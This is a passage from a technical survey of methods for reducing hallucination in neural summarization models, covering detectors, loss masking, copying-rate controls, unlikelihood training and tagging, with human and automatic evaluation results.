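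The labels matched hand labels on 82% of the arcs in a sample of 100 sentence pairs. On unseen data of the same kind, the detector classified 88.4% of arcs correctly, compared with 72.7% for always answering "supported".

### Why artificial errors failed on XSum

The 2020 paper had already shown that a detector trained on artificial errors can do poorly on real model output. Goyal and Durrett trained one version of the detector on sentences in which a program had swapped words at random. It classified 98.5% of arcs correctly in other sentences with swapped words, but only 71.6% in the paraphrase model's output, slightly less than always answering "supported" would score. On sentences where a program had replaced words with synonyms and every arc was still supported, its accuracy was 29.6%. The detector had learned to recognize signs that a program had swapped words, and it treated harmless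 rewording as an error.

In 2021, Goyal and Durrett compared two kinds of artificial data for summarization, one made by swapping names, numbers or pronouns in correct text and the other made from improbable paraphrases. They used 50,000 examples of each kind to train detectors that give a whole summary one label. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 50%, even on XSum, where most summaries are unfaithful.

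| Training data | Unit labeled | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 swapped names, numbers or pronouns | Whole summary | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| 50,000 improbable paraphrases | Whole summary | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 human-labeled XSum examples | Whole summary | – | 65.6% |
| 2,000 human-labeled XSum examples | Arc | – | 78.7% |

Both artificial datasets were useful on CNN/DM and nearly useless on XSum. To find out why, Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors in 100 XSum summaries, 50 CNN/DM summaries and 50 examples from each artificial dataset. On CNN/DM, 93% of the models' errors were intrinsic, meaning that they distorted something in the article. On XSum, 62% were extrinsic, meaning that they added a plausible fact that was not in the article. Most of the artificial errors were intrinsic (66% of those from swapping and 51% from paraphrasing), so the artificial datasets contained relatively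 few examples of the main kind of error that XSum models make.

The mismatch in error types is probably only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues' refilled sentences imitate extrinsic errors, yet their detector still marked many faithful words on XSum as hallucinated. XSum summaries also reword the article heavily, so a detector has to distinguish unsupported statements from supported ones worded differently from the article. Human-labeled summaries include real examples of both.

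The human labels were the spans that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had highlighted. With 2,000 labeled examples, one twenty-fifth as many as in the artificial datasets, the whole-summary detector improved to 65.6% and the arc detector reached 78.7%. The arc detector probably did better because it was trained on the location of each error, not just on whether a summary contained one.

The 78.7% figure measures decisions about whole summaries, so it does not show how often the detector picked the right words, which masking depends on. The training and test labels also came from the same annotation project, so the detector may do worse on summaries by later models, which contain different errors.

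### Masking in summarization

Goyal and Durrett then used the arc detector during training to leave unsupported words in XSum's references out of the loss. One reference called a coin "medieval", which was true but not stated in the article. The detector can mark that word, and the model can still learn from the rest of the sentence.

Training started from a BART model already trained on XSum and continued on 50,000 XSum examples, about a quarter of the full training set. The loss included only the words that the detector accepted. The same detector marked 23.7% of the words in the new summaries as wrong, compared with 32.2% after ordinary training. It found at least one error in 61.4% of the summaries, compared with 74.0%.

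A model trained with a detector's labels may learn only to satisfy that detector, so the human ratings matter more. Seven people rated the summaries of each of 50 articles. The average factuality score, out of 100, was 37.4 for ordinary training, 39.1 for loss truncation and 46.5 for masking. Masking's gain of 9.1 points over ordinary training is equivalent to every rater changing four or five of the 50 summaries from unfaithful to faithful. The gain from loss truncation is equivalent to less than one summary. The comparison supports the idea that labels based on the source document are better than labels based on loss, but the sample is small.

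Even with masking, the average score stayed below 50, partly because of detector errors. Another reason may be that the model had already learned from XSum's unsupported references before masking began, and masking does not directly train it to unlearn them. The improvement probably came from further training on supported words, which can change what the model writes elsewhere because all its predictions share the same weights.

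### Effects on coverage and fluency

Goyal and Durrett did not report ROUGE, coverage or fluency for the masked model, so their results cannot rule out that any gain in faithfulness came from shorter or vaguer summaries.

Other researchers later measured ROUGE when they used the method as a baseline. Cao and Wang (2021) tested the model that Goyal and Durrett had released in *CLIFF*. Cao, Ma and colleagues included the method in their tests of MUFASSA, and Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) included it in their own tests in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*. In *FactPEGASUS*, Wan and Bansal (2022) applied masking themselves to BART-base, a smaller version of BART. The table gives the XSum results, with the score for ordinary training first in each pair. Higher is better on all the measures. QuestEval generates questions and checks whether the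 summary and the article give the same answers, SummaC measures entailment, and FactCC is a classifier trained on artificial errors.

| Test | Ordinary model | ROUGE-L | Faithfulness measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Wang | BART | 37.14, 30.35 | QuestEval 33.09, 32.25; FactCC 23.92, 21.83 |
| Cao, Ma and colleagues | BART | 37.19, 30.32 | QuestEval 36.66, 36.38; SummaC 24.36, 23.81 |
| Dixit and colleagues | PEGASUS | 39.26, 30.22 | FactCC 24.33, 26.66 |
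| Wan and Bansal | BART-base | 33.78, 31.78 | FactCC 23.99, 25.43 |

In the first three rows, the masked model scores much lower on ROUGE and shows little or no gain in faithfulness. But the three groups probably tested the same released model, since its ROUGE-L is almost identical in all three rows (30.35, 30.32 and 30.22). If so, the rows are one test repeated three times, which makes them weaker evidence against masking than they appear. Dixit and colleagues also compared the masked model with PEGASUS, a different pretrained model, so part of the gap they found is not due to masking.

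It is also uncertain how well this model represents the method. Cao and Wang say the model was trained only on examples without arc errors, which would mean dropping whole references instead of masking words. Cao, Ma and colleagues say it was trained with masking, and they give another reason for its low scores: the parser needs text in a different format from the ordinary text BART was pretrained on. If they are right, some of the lost ROUGE comes from the format and not from missing content. The hallucinated references must account for some of it too.

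The faithfulness measures are inconclusive. Cao and Wang checked several of them against human error labels on XSum. The correlation with the share of wrong tokens, ideally −1, was −0.43 for QuestEval and −0.02 for FactCC. The FactCC gains in the last two rows are therefore little evidence of better faithfulness. QuestEval is more reliable, and the released model scored slightly worse on it than ordinary BART in both tests.

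Wan and Bansal's experiment is the most informative of the four because they trained the masked model themselves and asked people to rate its summaries. ROUGE-L fell by only 2 points. On 100 XSum articles, raters judged 32.0% of the summaries factual and 61.7% informative, compared with 24.7% and 61.3% for ordinary training. The gain in factuality is close to what Goyal and Durrett found, and coverage does not seem to have fallen. On two other datasets, Gigaword and WikiHow (how-to articles), ROUGE-L changed by less than half a point. None of the four groups had people rate the fluency of this method's summaries.

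## Whether faithfulness was gained by copying, 2021 to 2023

Loss truncation and loss masking both raised human ratings of faithfulness, but Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Faithful or Extractive?* that the models may have done this by copying more of the article. More copying tends to raise the faithfulness score even if the model is no better at rewording, so Ladhak and colleagues compared methods at equal abstractiveness.

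Automatic measures cannot show whether faithfulness was gained by copying, because their scores also rise with copying. Among BART models that Ladhak and colleagues trained on Gigaword, those that copied more scored higher on entailment, FactCC, and Goyal and Durrett's arc detector.

### A control for copying

Ladhak and colleagues measured copying as the percentage of a summary's words that come from the article, called the copying rate here. (They call it coverage, but it doesn't measure how much important content a summary keeps.) If an article contains every word of "The council voted to shut the library" except "shut", the copying rate is six out of seven, or 86%.

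They sorted the training pairs by the copying rate of the reference summary and split them into four groups of roughly equal size. They trained one BART model on each group, with no technique for improving faithfulness. These four control models wrote summaries of the same 200 articles, and three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each summary. The faithfulness score is the percentage of favorable judgments.

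Plotting the four scores against the four copying rates gives the faithfulness-abstractiveness curve, which shows how much faithfulness a model can get from copying alone. If a new method has a faithfulness score *F* and a copying rate *k*, and *C(k)* is the height of the curve at that rate, the quantity of interest is

gap = F − C(k).

Suppose that control models with copying rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% score 70, 78, 84 and 88 for faithfulness, and that an ordinary model copies 72% of its words and scores 77. Method A scores 85, a gain of 8 points, but copies 85% of its words. A curve joining the control models' scores is at 86 for that copying rate, halfway between 84 and 88, so method A is 1 point below it. Method B scores 82 and still copies 72%, where the curve is at 79.2, so it is 2.8 points above the curve. Although method A scores higher, only method B is more faithful than a control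 model with the same copying rate.

### Which methods fell below the curve

Ladhak and colleagues ran the test on Gigaword headlines and on WikiHow, where the model summarizes a paragraph of instructions in one sentence. They avoided CNN/DM because its references copy too much and XSum because so many of its references are hallucinated. The control models behaved as expected:

| References used for training | Gigaword copying rate | Gigaword faithfulness | WikiHow copying rate | WikiHow faithfulness |
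|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

(The paper's own table of these values seems to have its WikiHow headings swapped, since only the order above agrees with its other results.)

The next table compares the other models with the curve. Its last two columns are based on linear interpolation between neighboring control models, with gaps calculated before rounding. The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' remedy.

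| Dataset | Model | Copying rate | Faithfulness | Curve at that rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Gigaword | Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Gigaword | Loss masking | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Gigaword | Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| WikiHow | Ordinary training | 82.8% | 86.9% | 88.2% | −1.2 |
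| WikiHow | Loss truncation | 84.9% | 87.8% | 88.7% | −0.9 |
| WikiHow | Loss masking | 84.2% | 88.8% | 88.5% | +0.3 |
| WikiHow | Selector | 78.7% | 87.8% | 86.7% | +1.2 |

Loss truncation was below the curve on both datasets. Loss masking was below it on Gigaword and slightly above it on WikiHow. Most of these gaps are very small. With three judgments on each of 200 summaries, a gap of 0.6 points is about four judgments out of 600, and the sampling error on a score near 87% is roughly two points. The results support the claim that neither method reliably beat the control, but not that either was worse.

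Ladhak and colleagues also concluded that the published gains came mainly from copying, but their numbers support this less well. On Gigaword, loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points and the copying rate by 3.4 points. The curve is nearly flat there, so the extra copying would account for only about 0.6 points. Most of the rest came from closing the gap between ordinary training and the curve. This makes loss truncation look better than the headline result does, although training on a well-chosen quarter of the data would have done just as well.

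The control may also be stricter than it looks, because some of the faithfulness attributed to copying may come from cleaner training data. A reference with many words from outside the article is more likely to contain unsupported facts, so choosing references with a high copying rate probably removes some hallucinated ones.

Wan and Bansal later compared their own system, FactPEGASUS, with the same Gigaword curve, using the same articles and rater instructions, and found that it was above the curve. FactPEGASUS combines pretraining on faithful sentences, corrected references, and a loss that contrasts faithful and unfaithful summaries, so the result shows that training can beat the control but not which part was responsible.

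### The selector

The selector chooses among the four control models' summaries without changing the models. For each article, a version of FactCC scores the four candidates for faithfulness, and the selector picks the most abstractive one whose score is above a threshold. Ladhak and colleagues had to fine-tune FactCC on the human ratings they had collected for the curve, because the original version did not transfer to these datasets. They trained it on nine tenths of the ratings at a time and applied it to the remaining tenth.

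On both datasets, the selector's summaries were more abstractive than the ordinary model's and about one point more faithful. The selector's advantage over the curve shrank when the threshold was set to favor safer choices. On Gigaword, the strictest setting had a copying rate of 79.9% and a faithfulness score of 88.0%, about 0.1 points above the curve.

A perfect selector would do much better. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human ratings to choose the most faithful candidate, breaking ties in favor of the most abstractive, 98.0% of judgments on Gigaword were favorable at a copying rate of 63.6%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings both chose the summaries and scored them. Still, at least one of the four models had written an acceptable summary for nearly every article, and the main difficulty was recognizing it. The selector also has a practical drawback, since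 it needs four summarizers and a set of human ratings for each new kind of document.

### Forcing a model to reword

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, kept each trained model fixed and changed how much it could copy while generating summaries. This avoids the problem of control models with cleaner training data.

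For every run of words that a candidate summary copies from the article, their program multiplies the candidate's probability by

λ = 2^(−n²/h²),

where *n* is the length of the run and *h* sets the strength of the penalty. With *h* = 4, a copied run of two words multiplies the probability by 0.84, a run of four by 0.5 and a run of eight by 0.06. The square makes one long copied phrase much more costly than several short ones. With *h* = 2, a run of four words already costs a factor of 16. Dividing by λ instead of multiplying rewards copying.

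A score called MINT measures how abstractive a summary is. It averages several kinds of overlap with the article (runs of one to four words, and the longest sequence of words in the same order) and subtracts the result from 100%. In one example, the article reported that a zoo's panda cub had made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. Summaries with MINT scores of 46.1% and 67.2% were correct, but one with a score of 79.5% wrongly stated that the cub was born on Wednesday in a birth that lasted five minutes.

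Dreyer and colleagues applied this to four BART models. Two were trained on Multi-News, in which each editor-written summary covers a cluster of articles. The input was cut to 800 words for one of these models and 500 for the other. For each of 17 combinations of model and penalty, three crowd workers judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries. The table gives the two ends of each model's range. The fourth column gives the drop in faithfulness per 10 points of MINT between those ends, and the last gives faithfulness at a MINT score of 50%, which they read from a trend line.

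| Training data | MINT range | Faithful sentences | Drop per 10 points | Faithful at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 9.7% to 70.8% | 94.8% to 76.7% | 3.0 | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 26.8% to 76.2% | 82.2% to 53.5% | 5.8 | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 33.6% to 79.7% | 73.5% to 46.5% | 5.9 | 64.4% |
| XSum | 55.8% to 88.3% | 53.7% to 40.7% | 4.0 | 56.7% |

Faithfulness fell in every case as abstractiveness rose, but about half as fast for the CNN/DM model as for the Multi-News models. At equal abstractiveness, the CNN/DM model was almost 28 points more faithful than the XSum model, although the XSum value lies slightly outside the range that Dreyer and colleagues measured. Copying therefore explains only part of the well-known difference between these datasets. XSum's hallucinated references probably explain much of the rest.

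Results from the two Multi-News models support the same conclusion. Cutting the input to 500 words left more of each reference summary unsupported, and the resulting model was 4.5 points less faithful than the other at equal abstractiveness.

Ladhak and colleagues did not test loss masking, which raised human ratings on XSum by 9.1 points in Goyal and Durrett's study. At 4 points of faithfulness per 10 points of MINT, copying alone would explain that gain only if the MINT score fell by about 23 points. The two studies used different raters and questions, so this estimate is rough, but a small increase in copying seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

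A summarizer that copies accurately may be acceptable, and some later researchers have deliberately made models copy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reuse the wording of a supplied text when answering questions. For summaries, Dreyer and colleagues found that readers' preferences depended on how much the model already copied. On CNN/DM, where BART copies heavily, raters found the version with a moderate copying penalty more informative in 46.5% of cases and the unpenalized version in 36.5%. On XSum, they usually saw no difference.

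The link between copying and faithfulness may be weaker in large language models. *UniSumEval* (2024) had people check summaries from nine models sentence by sentence. It found no statistical relationship between abstractiveness and faithfulness for GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. All three models' faithfulness scores averaged above 96%, so there was little variation for abstractiveness to explain.

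### Saying less

A model can also raise its faithfulness score by leaving things out. Most faithfulness scores measure precision, the share of a summary's claims that the source document supports. They do not measure recall, the share of the source's important facts that the summary includes.

The news item behind the library summary has four main facts: the vote to close the library, the day of the vote, the closing date and the saving. The library summary includes all four and adds the protests, so its precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and its recall is 1. A summary that reads "Millbrook council voted to close the Marsh Lane library" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The second summary ranks higher on precision, but F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.89 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

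Scores that count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any error favor short summaries for a different reason. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, about 14% of three-sentence summaries will contain one, but only 5% of one-sentence summaries will. The hallucination rate falls by almost two thirds, although the model is no more accurate. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a drop from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model under a length limit, and acknowledges that shorter summaries have fewer places for errors. Stopping early may help even more than it would if errors were spread evenly, because *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the final part of a summary was usually the least faithful.

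Human ratings have the same problem if raters judge only faithfulness. The rating rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent even if it omits all the specific details. That is a reasonable definition of faithfulness, but it doesn't penalize vagueness.

Measuring coverage as well as faithfulness can change which model looks best. In *UniSumEval*, Claude 2.1 was the most faithful model at 97.4%, but its summaries covered only 50.4% of the key facts. GPT-4-turbo was 96.8% faithful and covered 66.3%. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) found a larger reversal outside summarization, when models explained Formula 1 racing decisions from data that contain every relevant fact. Among six models writing in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision (0.89) but the lowest F1 score, because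 its recall was only 0.46. In a test of five models in English, asking for every supportable fact lowered average recall from 0.60 to 0.47.

Models can also learn to exploit this weakness during training. Wan and Bansal tried a more aggressive way of correcting references, which cut the share of XSum sentences with errors by 59%, compared with 36% for the version they adopted, but they warned that it could make summaries less informative. The risk is greater when the faithfulness score is the training target, and later work on reinforcement learning measured such losses in informativeness.

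### What a study has to report

To rule out copying as the cause of a faithfulness gain, a study has to report human faithfulness ratings and the copying rate, and compare both with a control that copies equally. The control can be a set of models trained on different references or one model with several copying penalties. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports a 29.89% relative gain in faithfulness on XSum for a 7.27% relative loss of abstractiveness. Those percentages measure different quantities, and without a curve of faithfulness against copying rate, nobody can tell how much the extra copying alone would have raised faithfulness.

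To rule out the possibility that summaries became more faithful by omitting information, the study should list the key facts in the source document and report the share that the summaries include. *FineSurE* (2024) calls this share completeness and reports it alongside the share of faithful sentences. ROUGE is a poor substitute when the reference summaries contain hallucinations. The study should also report the average summary length and the number of refusals.

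Both checks have to cover the same summaries, because a vague sentence can pass the copying test if its wording is new. Given a paragraph that advised people with bowel disease to drink at least eight glasses of water a day, Ladhak and colleagues' selector chose "Drink plenty of fluids to stay hydrated." The sentence is faithful and reworded, but it leaves out the amount.

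## Penalizing and tagging unfaithful text, 2020 to 2024

Loss masking stops a model from learning hallucinated tokens, but it doesn't lower the probability of those the model already tends to write. Unlikelihood training does this by adding a loss that penalizes tokens labeled as hallucinated. Tagging keeps the ordinary loss and marks each training example with how faithful its target is, so that a user can later request faithful summaries.

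### The unlikelihood loss and its gradient

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalized tokens that had already appeared. In summarization, the tokens to penalize are those with a hallucination label. If *pₜ* is the probability of the target token at position *t*, the loss is

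L = − Σ log pₜ (unlabeled tokens) − α Σ log(1 − pₜ) (labeled tokens),

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The derivative of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own raw score *z* is p(1 − p), and the derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to *p* is 1/(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

∂/∂z [−log(1 − p)] = p.

Training therefore pushes the score down with a strength equal to the token's probability, p, so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. The table compares this with ordinary training, which pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p.

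| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood loss | Downward push from the penalty | Upward push from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the library summary, the half-trained model gave "despite", "street" and "protests" a probability of 0.02 each. With α = 1, the penalty adds only 0.06 to the masked loss of 11.8, so at this stage it has almost the same effect as masking. The penalty matters more once the model has learned to produce such words. If "despite" has a probability of 0.3 after "yearly", the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.3.

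The penalty also raises the score of every other token *j*, with a strength of

pⱼ × p / (1 − p).

If the full stop has a probability of 0.6, it receives a push of 0.26, and the remaining tokens share 0.04. The penalty can therefore train the model to stop after "yearly", which masking cannot. But the largest push goes to the most probable alternative to "despite", so if that were "amid", the model would become more likely to write "amid street protests".

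The penalty may push fairly weakly against invented words. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) used the language model Flan-T5 XL to score the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The first token of a hallucinated span had an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for faithful tokens. True details that the article omits can have much higher probabilities. In one BART summary from *CLIFF*, the first token of the erroneous "Manchester City" had a probability of 0.10, while "Wayne", which correctly completed Wayne Rooney's name but was not in the article, had 0.92. If both were labeled as hallucinations, the penalty would push about nine times as hard against the correct name.

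### Penalizing contradictions in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used the unlikelihood loss on chatbots that contradicted themselves. Their data were sentence pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, was neutral or contradicted it. They trained the chatbots normally on the first two kinds of pair and penalized every token of the contradictory sentences.

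Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Before the penalty, contradictory replies had an average perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7, probably because the contradictions reused many words from the sentence before. After the penalty, contradictory replies averaged 248.9 and neutral ones 39.4. Given one reply of each kind, the model assigned the neutral one a higher probability 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was smaller when the context was a full conversation, with the perplexity of contradictions rising from 35.9 to 63.5.

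These tests scored replies that the researchers supplied, so they don't show how often the chatbot contradicted itself when writing its own. Conversation also differs from summarization in that a neutral sentence, which the context neither supports nor contradicts, is fine in a reply but would be an extrinsic hallucination in a summary.

### Tagging the training examples

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) tested tags on WikiBio, a dataset that pairs a table of facts about a person with the first sentence of their Wikipedia biography. About 62% of those sentences contain information not in the table.

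Filippova scored each sentence for hallucination in two ways. One score is the share of its words that are missing from the table. The other compares a model given the table with one that is not. It counts a token as hallucinated if the model with the table predicted a different token and gave the actual token a lower probability than the other model did. Suppose a table lists a profession but no nationality, and the sentence reads "is a french writer". After "is a", the model with the table predicts "writer", so it gives "french" a lower probability than the other model does.

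The program then sorted the examples into five groups by score and put a tag for the group at the start of each input. The loss is the ordinary one, with the tag as part of the context:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | tag, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The model can learn grammar and content from all the data and associate invented details with the tags for noisy examples. When it writes, the input always carries the tag for the cleanest group. People rated the output for 200 tables:

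| Training method | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from missing words | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from comparing two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data worked much worse. The resulting model had a BLEU score of 31.9, compared with 41.0 for ordinary training and about 36 for both tagged models, and it left out more of the table, according to automatic scoring.

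The score based on missing words improved faithfulness more, but it also rewards copying. It gave a bad score to a sentence calling Ozren Nedoklan "a yugoslav footballer and manager" because the table had no entry for occupation, although the clubs in the table made his occupation clear. The score based on comparing two models was perfect for the same sentence.

In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) trained models on XLSum, which extends XSum's design to BBC articles in 45 languages. According to an entailment model, the articles supported only 41% of the reference summaries, averaged across languages. They compared training on all the references, training on only the supported ones, and training on all of them with a tag marking each as supported or not.

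Each model was saved at two points in training, the one with the best ROUGE and the one with the best entailment score. Three people then rated the summaries of 100 articles per language.

| Training method | Version saved at best | Faithful | Good summary | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ROUGE | 44% | 37% | 0.93 |
| Ordinary | Entailment | 47% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Filtering | ROUGE | 46% | 39% | 0.89 |
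| Filtering | Entailment | 52% | 45% | 0.87 |
| Tags | ROUGE | 49% | 41% | 1.00 |
| Tags | Entailment | 47% | 40% | 0.81 |

The best filtered version beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. Among the versions with the best ROUGE, however, tagging did better than filtering and produced summaries as long as the references. The raters' definition of a good summary included accuracy, so that column does not measure coverage separately.

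Some of the benefit of filtering may have come from training on less data. The average entailment score was 64.4 for ordinary training, 72.2 for filtering, and 69.6 for training on a random subset the same size as the filtered one (all using the checkpoint with the best ROUGE). Random selection therefore produced about two thirds of the gain. Aharoni and colleagues also note that the entailment model's mistakes may affect tagging more than filtering, since tagging keeps the noisy examples that filtering discards.

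### Contrasting good summaries with corrupted ones

*CLIFF* trains on whole summaries that are known to be wrong. For each article, the positive examples are the reference and a reworded copy, made by translating the reference into German and back. The negative examples are faulty summaries. A program averages the model's internal representations of the tokens in each summary to get one vector *h*. For two positive examples with vectors *h₁* and *h₂*, the contrastive loss is

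− log [ exp(sim(h₁, h₂)) / Σₖ exp(sim(h₁, hₖ)) ],

where *sim* is cosine similarity and the sum covers all the other summaries of the article, good and bad. Training lowers this loss by moving the good summaries' vectors closer together and away from the bad ones. The model trains on the ordinary loss at the same time.

Cao and Wang produced negative examples in four ways. The first replaced a name in the reference summary with another from the article, such as the place name in a summary about an owl found in Flintshire. The second masked the place name and had BART fill the gap without access to the article, which put the owl in "a field in South Yorkshire". The third kept the text before the name and had a summarizer write a new ending. The fourth used the summarizer's own output when it had given a name or number a low probability.

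They also ran unlikelihood training on the same negative examples. With BART, contrastive training had a higher QuestEval score than unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons across XSum and CNN/DM. The differences from ordinary training were usually small, but unlikelihood training sometimes lowered scores considerably. Using the summarizer's own low-confidence summaries of XSum articles as negative examples, it reduced QuestEval from 33.1 to 32.0 and ROUGE-L from 37.1 to 32.0. Contrastive training on those summaries gave 33.4 and 36.2.

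One possible reason is that Cao and Wang penalized every token of each negative example, although many of the tokens were correct. Correct tokens tend to be more probable, and the penalty's gradient is larger for more probable tokens, so the penalty suppresses the correct tokens most.

Three people compared each model's summaries of 100 XSum articles with those of a model trained the ordinary way. They judged the best contrastive model's summary more factual in 31.3% of cases and less factual in 7.0%. The figures for unlikelihood training were 26.3% and 11.7%, but that model was trained on a different kind of negative example. Both methods lost some content. The raters found the contrastive model's summaries more informative in 8.7% of cases and less informative in 13.0%, and the unlikelihood model's more informative in 6.3% and less informative in 13.0%.

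### Removal, masking and penalties compared

Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini compared the main ways of using hallucination labels on one task. Their models took the body of a Wikipedia article in French, German, Chinese or Czech and generated a summary in English. The reference summary was the opening paragraph of the English article. All the models started from mBART50, a pretrained multilingual model.

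The labels came from INFUSE, which selects the document sentences most likely to support a claim and then scores whether they entail it. The lowest-scoring 10% of reference sentences were labeled hallucinated (20% for Chinese). In small samples, bilingual raters had found 37% to 48% of the sentences unsupported, so the labels would have missed most of the unsupported sentences in French, German and Czech even if every sentence labeled hallucinated was unsupported.

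Removal dropped the document-summary pairs with the lowest average scores. Masking ignored the loss on every token of a labeled sentence. The combined method penalized those tokens and added two kinds of tags. It gave each token a learned "yes" or "no" vector and placed markers at the start and end of each hallucinated passage. When generating summaries, the model always used the "yes" vector and could not produce the markers.

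The printed penalty formula has the wrong sign and would make hallucinated tokens more probable, so it is presumably a misprint of the standard loss. The formula also keeps the ordinary loss on tokens labeled as hallucinated. If the code did the same, the ordinary loss would push a token's probability p up with strength 1 − p, the penalty would push it down with strength αp, and the two would balance at p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, these tokens would stay at a probability of about 0.5 instead of falling toward zero.

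The table gives the results on the test sets. UniEval is a separate faithfulness score that compares the summary with the English version of the article. "Random" means removing the same number of pairs at random.

| Source language | Measure | Ordinary | Random | Removal | Masking | Penalty and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | INFUSE | 38.14 | 40.96 | 46.70 | 47.54 | 47.49 |
| French | UniEval | 55.17 | 55.08 | 56.86 | 56.69 | 57.21 |
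| French | ROUGE-L | 31.33 | 31.09 | 31.27 | 31.23 | 31.55 |
| German | INFUSE | 41.73 | 41.28 | 43.11 | 45.68 | 44.45 |
| German | UniEval | 57.60 | 56.47 | 58.26 | 58.35 | 58.61 |
| German | ROUGE-L | 32.15 | 32.01 | 32.04 | 32.23 | 32.31 |
| Chinese | INFUSE | 43.91 | 43.11 | 44.07 | 47.85 | 49.22 |
| Chinese | UniEval | 53.21 | 52.92 | 53.36 | 54.39 | 53.91 |
| Chinese | ROUGE-L | 31.57 | 30.43 | 31.46 | 31.36 | 31.48 |
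| Czech | INFUSE | 37.53 | 37.36 | 39.26 | 39.04 | 41.30 |
| Czech | UniEval | 57.51 | 57.19 | 57.69 | 57.45 | 58.55 |
| Czech | ROUGE-L | 32.94 | 31.81 | 32.82 | 32.70 | 32.65 |

The combined method raised INFUSE scores by 2.7 to 9.4 points over ordinary training, with almost no change in ROUGE-L. The labels were also chosen using INFUSE, so these gains probably overstate the improvement. UniEval scores rose by only 0.7 to 2.0 points. Masking and the combined method each had the higher INFUSE score in two languages, so the two methods differ little on the automatic measures.

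The combined method has a clearer advantage in the human ratings. Three people scored 20 summaries per method on a scale from 1 to 4, for French and for Chinese.

| Training method | French: faithfulness | French: informativeness | Chinese: faithfulness | Chinese: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.10 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 2.30 |
| Removal | 2.15 | 1.86 | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| Masking | 2.78 | 2.11 | 2.61 | 2.33 |
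| Penalty and tags | 2.96 | 2.26 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

Masking alone produced about four fifths of the combined method's faithfulness gain over ordinary training for French (0.86 points) and half of it for Chinese (1.05 points). If scores for individual summaries vary by about 0.8 points, the difference between two averages of 20 has a sampling error of about 0.25. The combined method's gains are much larger than this, but its lead over masking could easily be chance for French (0.18) and is only suggestive for Chinese (0.50). Agreement on faithfulness was also very low, and the third rater was one of the researchers. Informativeness meant coverage of the reference, so a summary could gain credit for repeating the reference's hallucinations.

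Removal did poorly here, although filtering produced the most faithful summaries in Aharoni and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that removal dropped only 10% or 20% of the pairs, while filtering dropped more than half. The references also differ in length. XLSum's are mostly single sentences, while the Wikipedia ones average about three, so dropping a Wikipedia pair can discard good sentences along with a bad one.

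Sentence-level labels seem a poor match for the penalty. If the whole library summary were labeled as hallucinated, the penalty would apply a downward push of 0.5 to each of the 17 supported and neutral tokens and 0.02 to each of the three hallucinated ones, so more than 99% of the total push would fall on tokens that are not hallucinated. A Wikipedia sentence with a very low entailment score probably contains more invented material than this summary, but the penalty still falls most heavily on its most predictable words. Token or span labels would avoid much of this problem. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used span labels on summaries written by large models.

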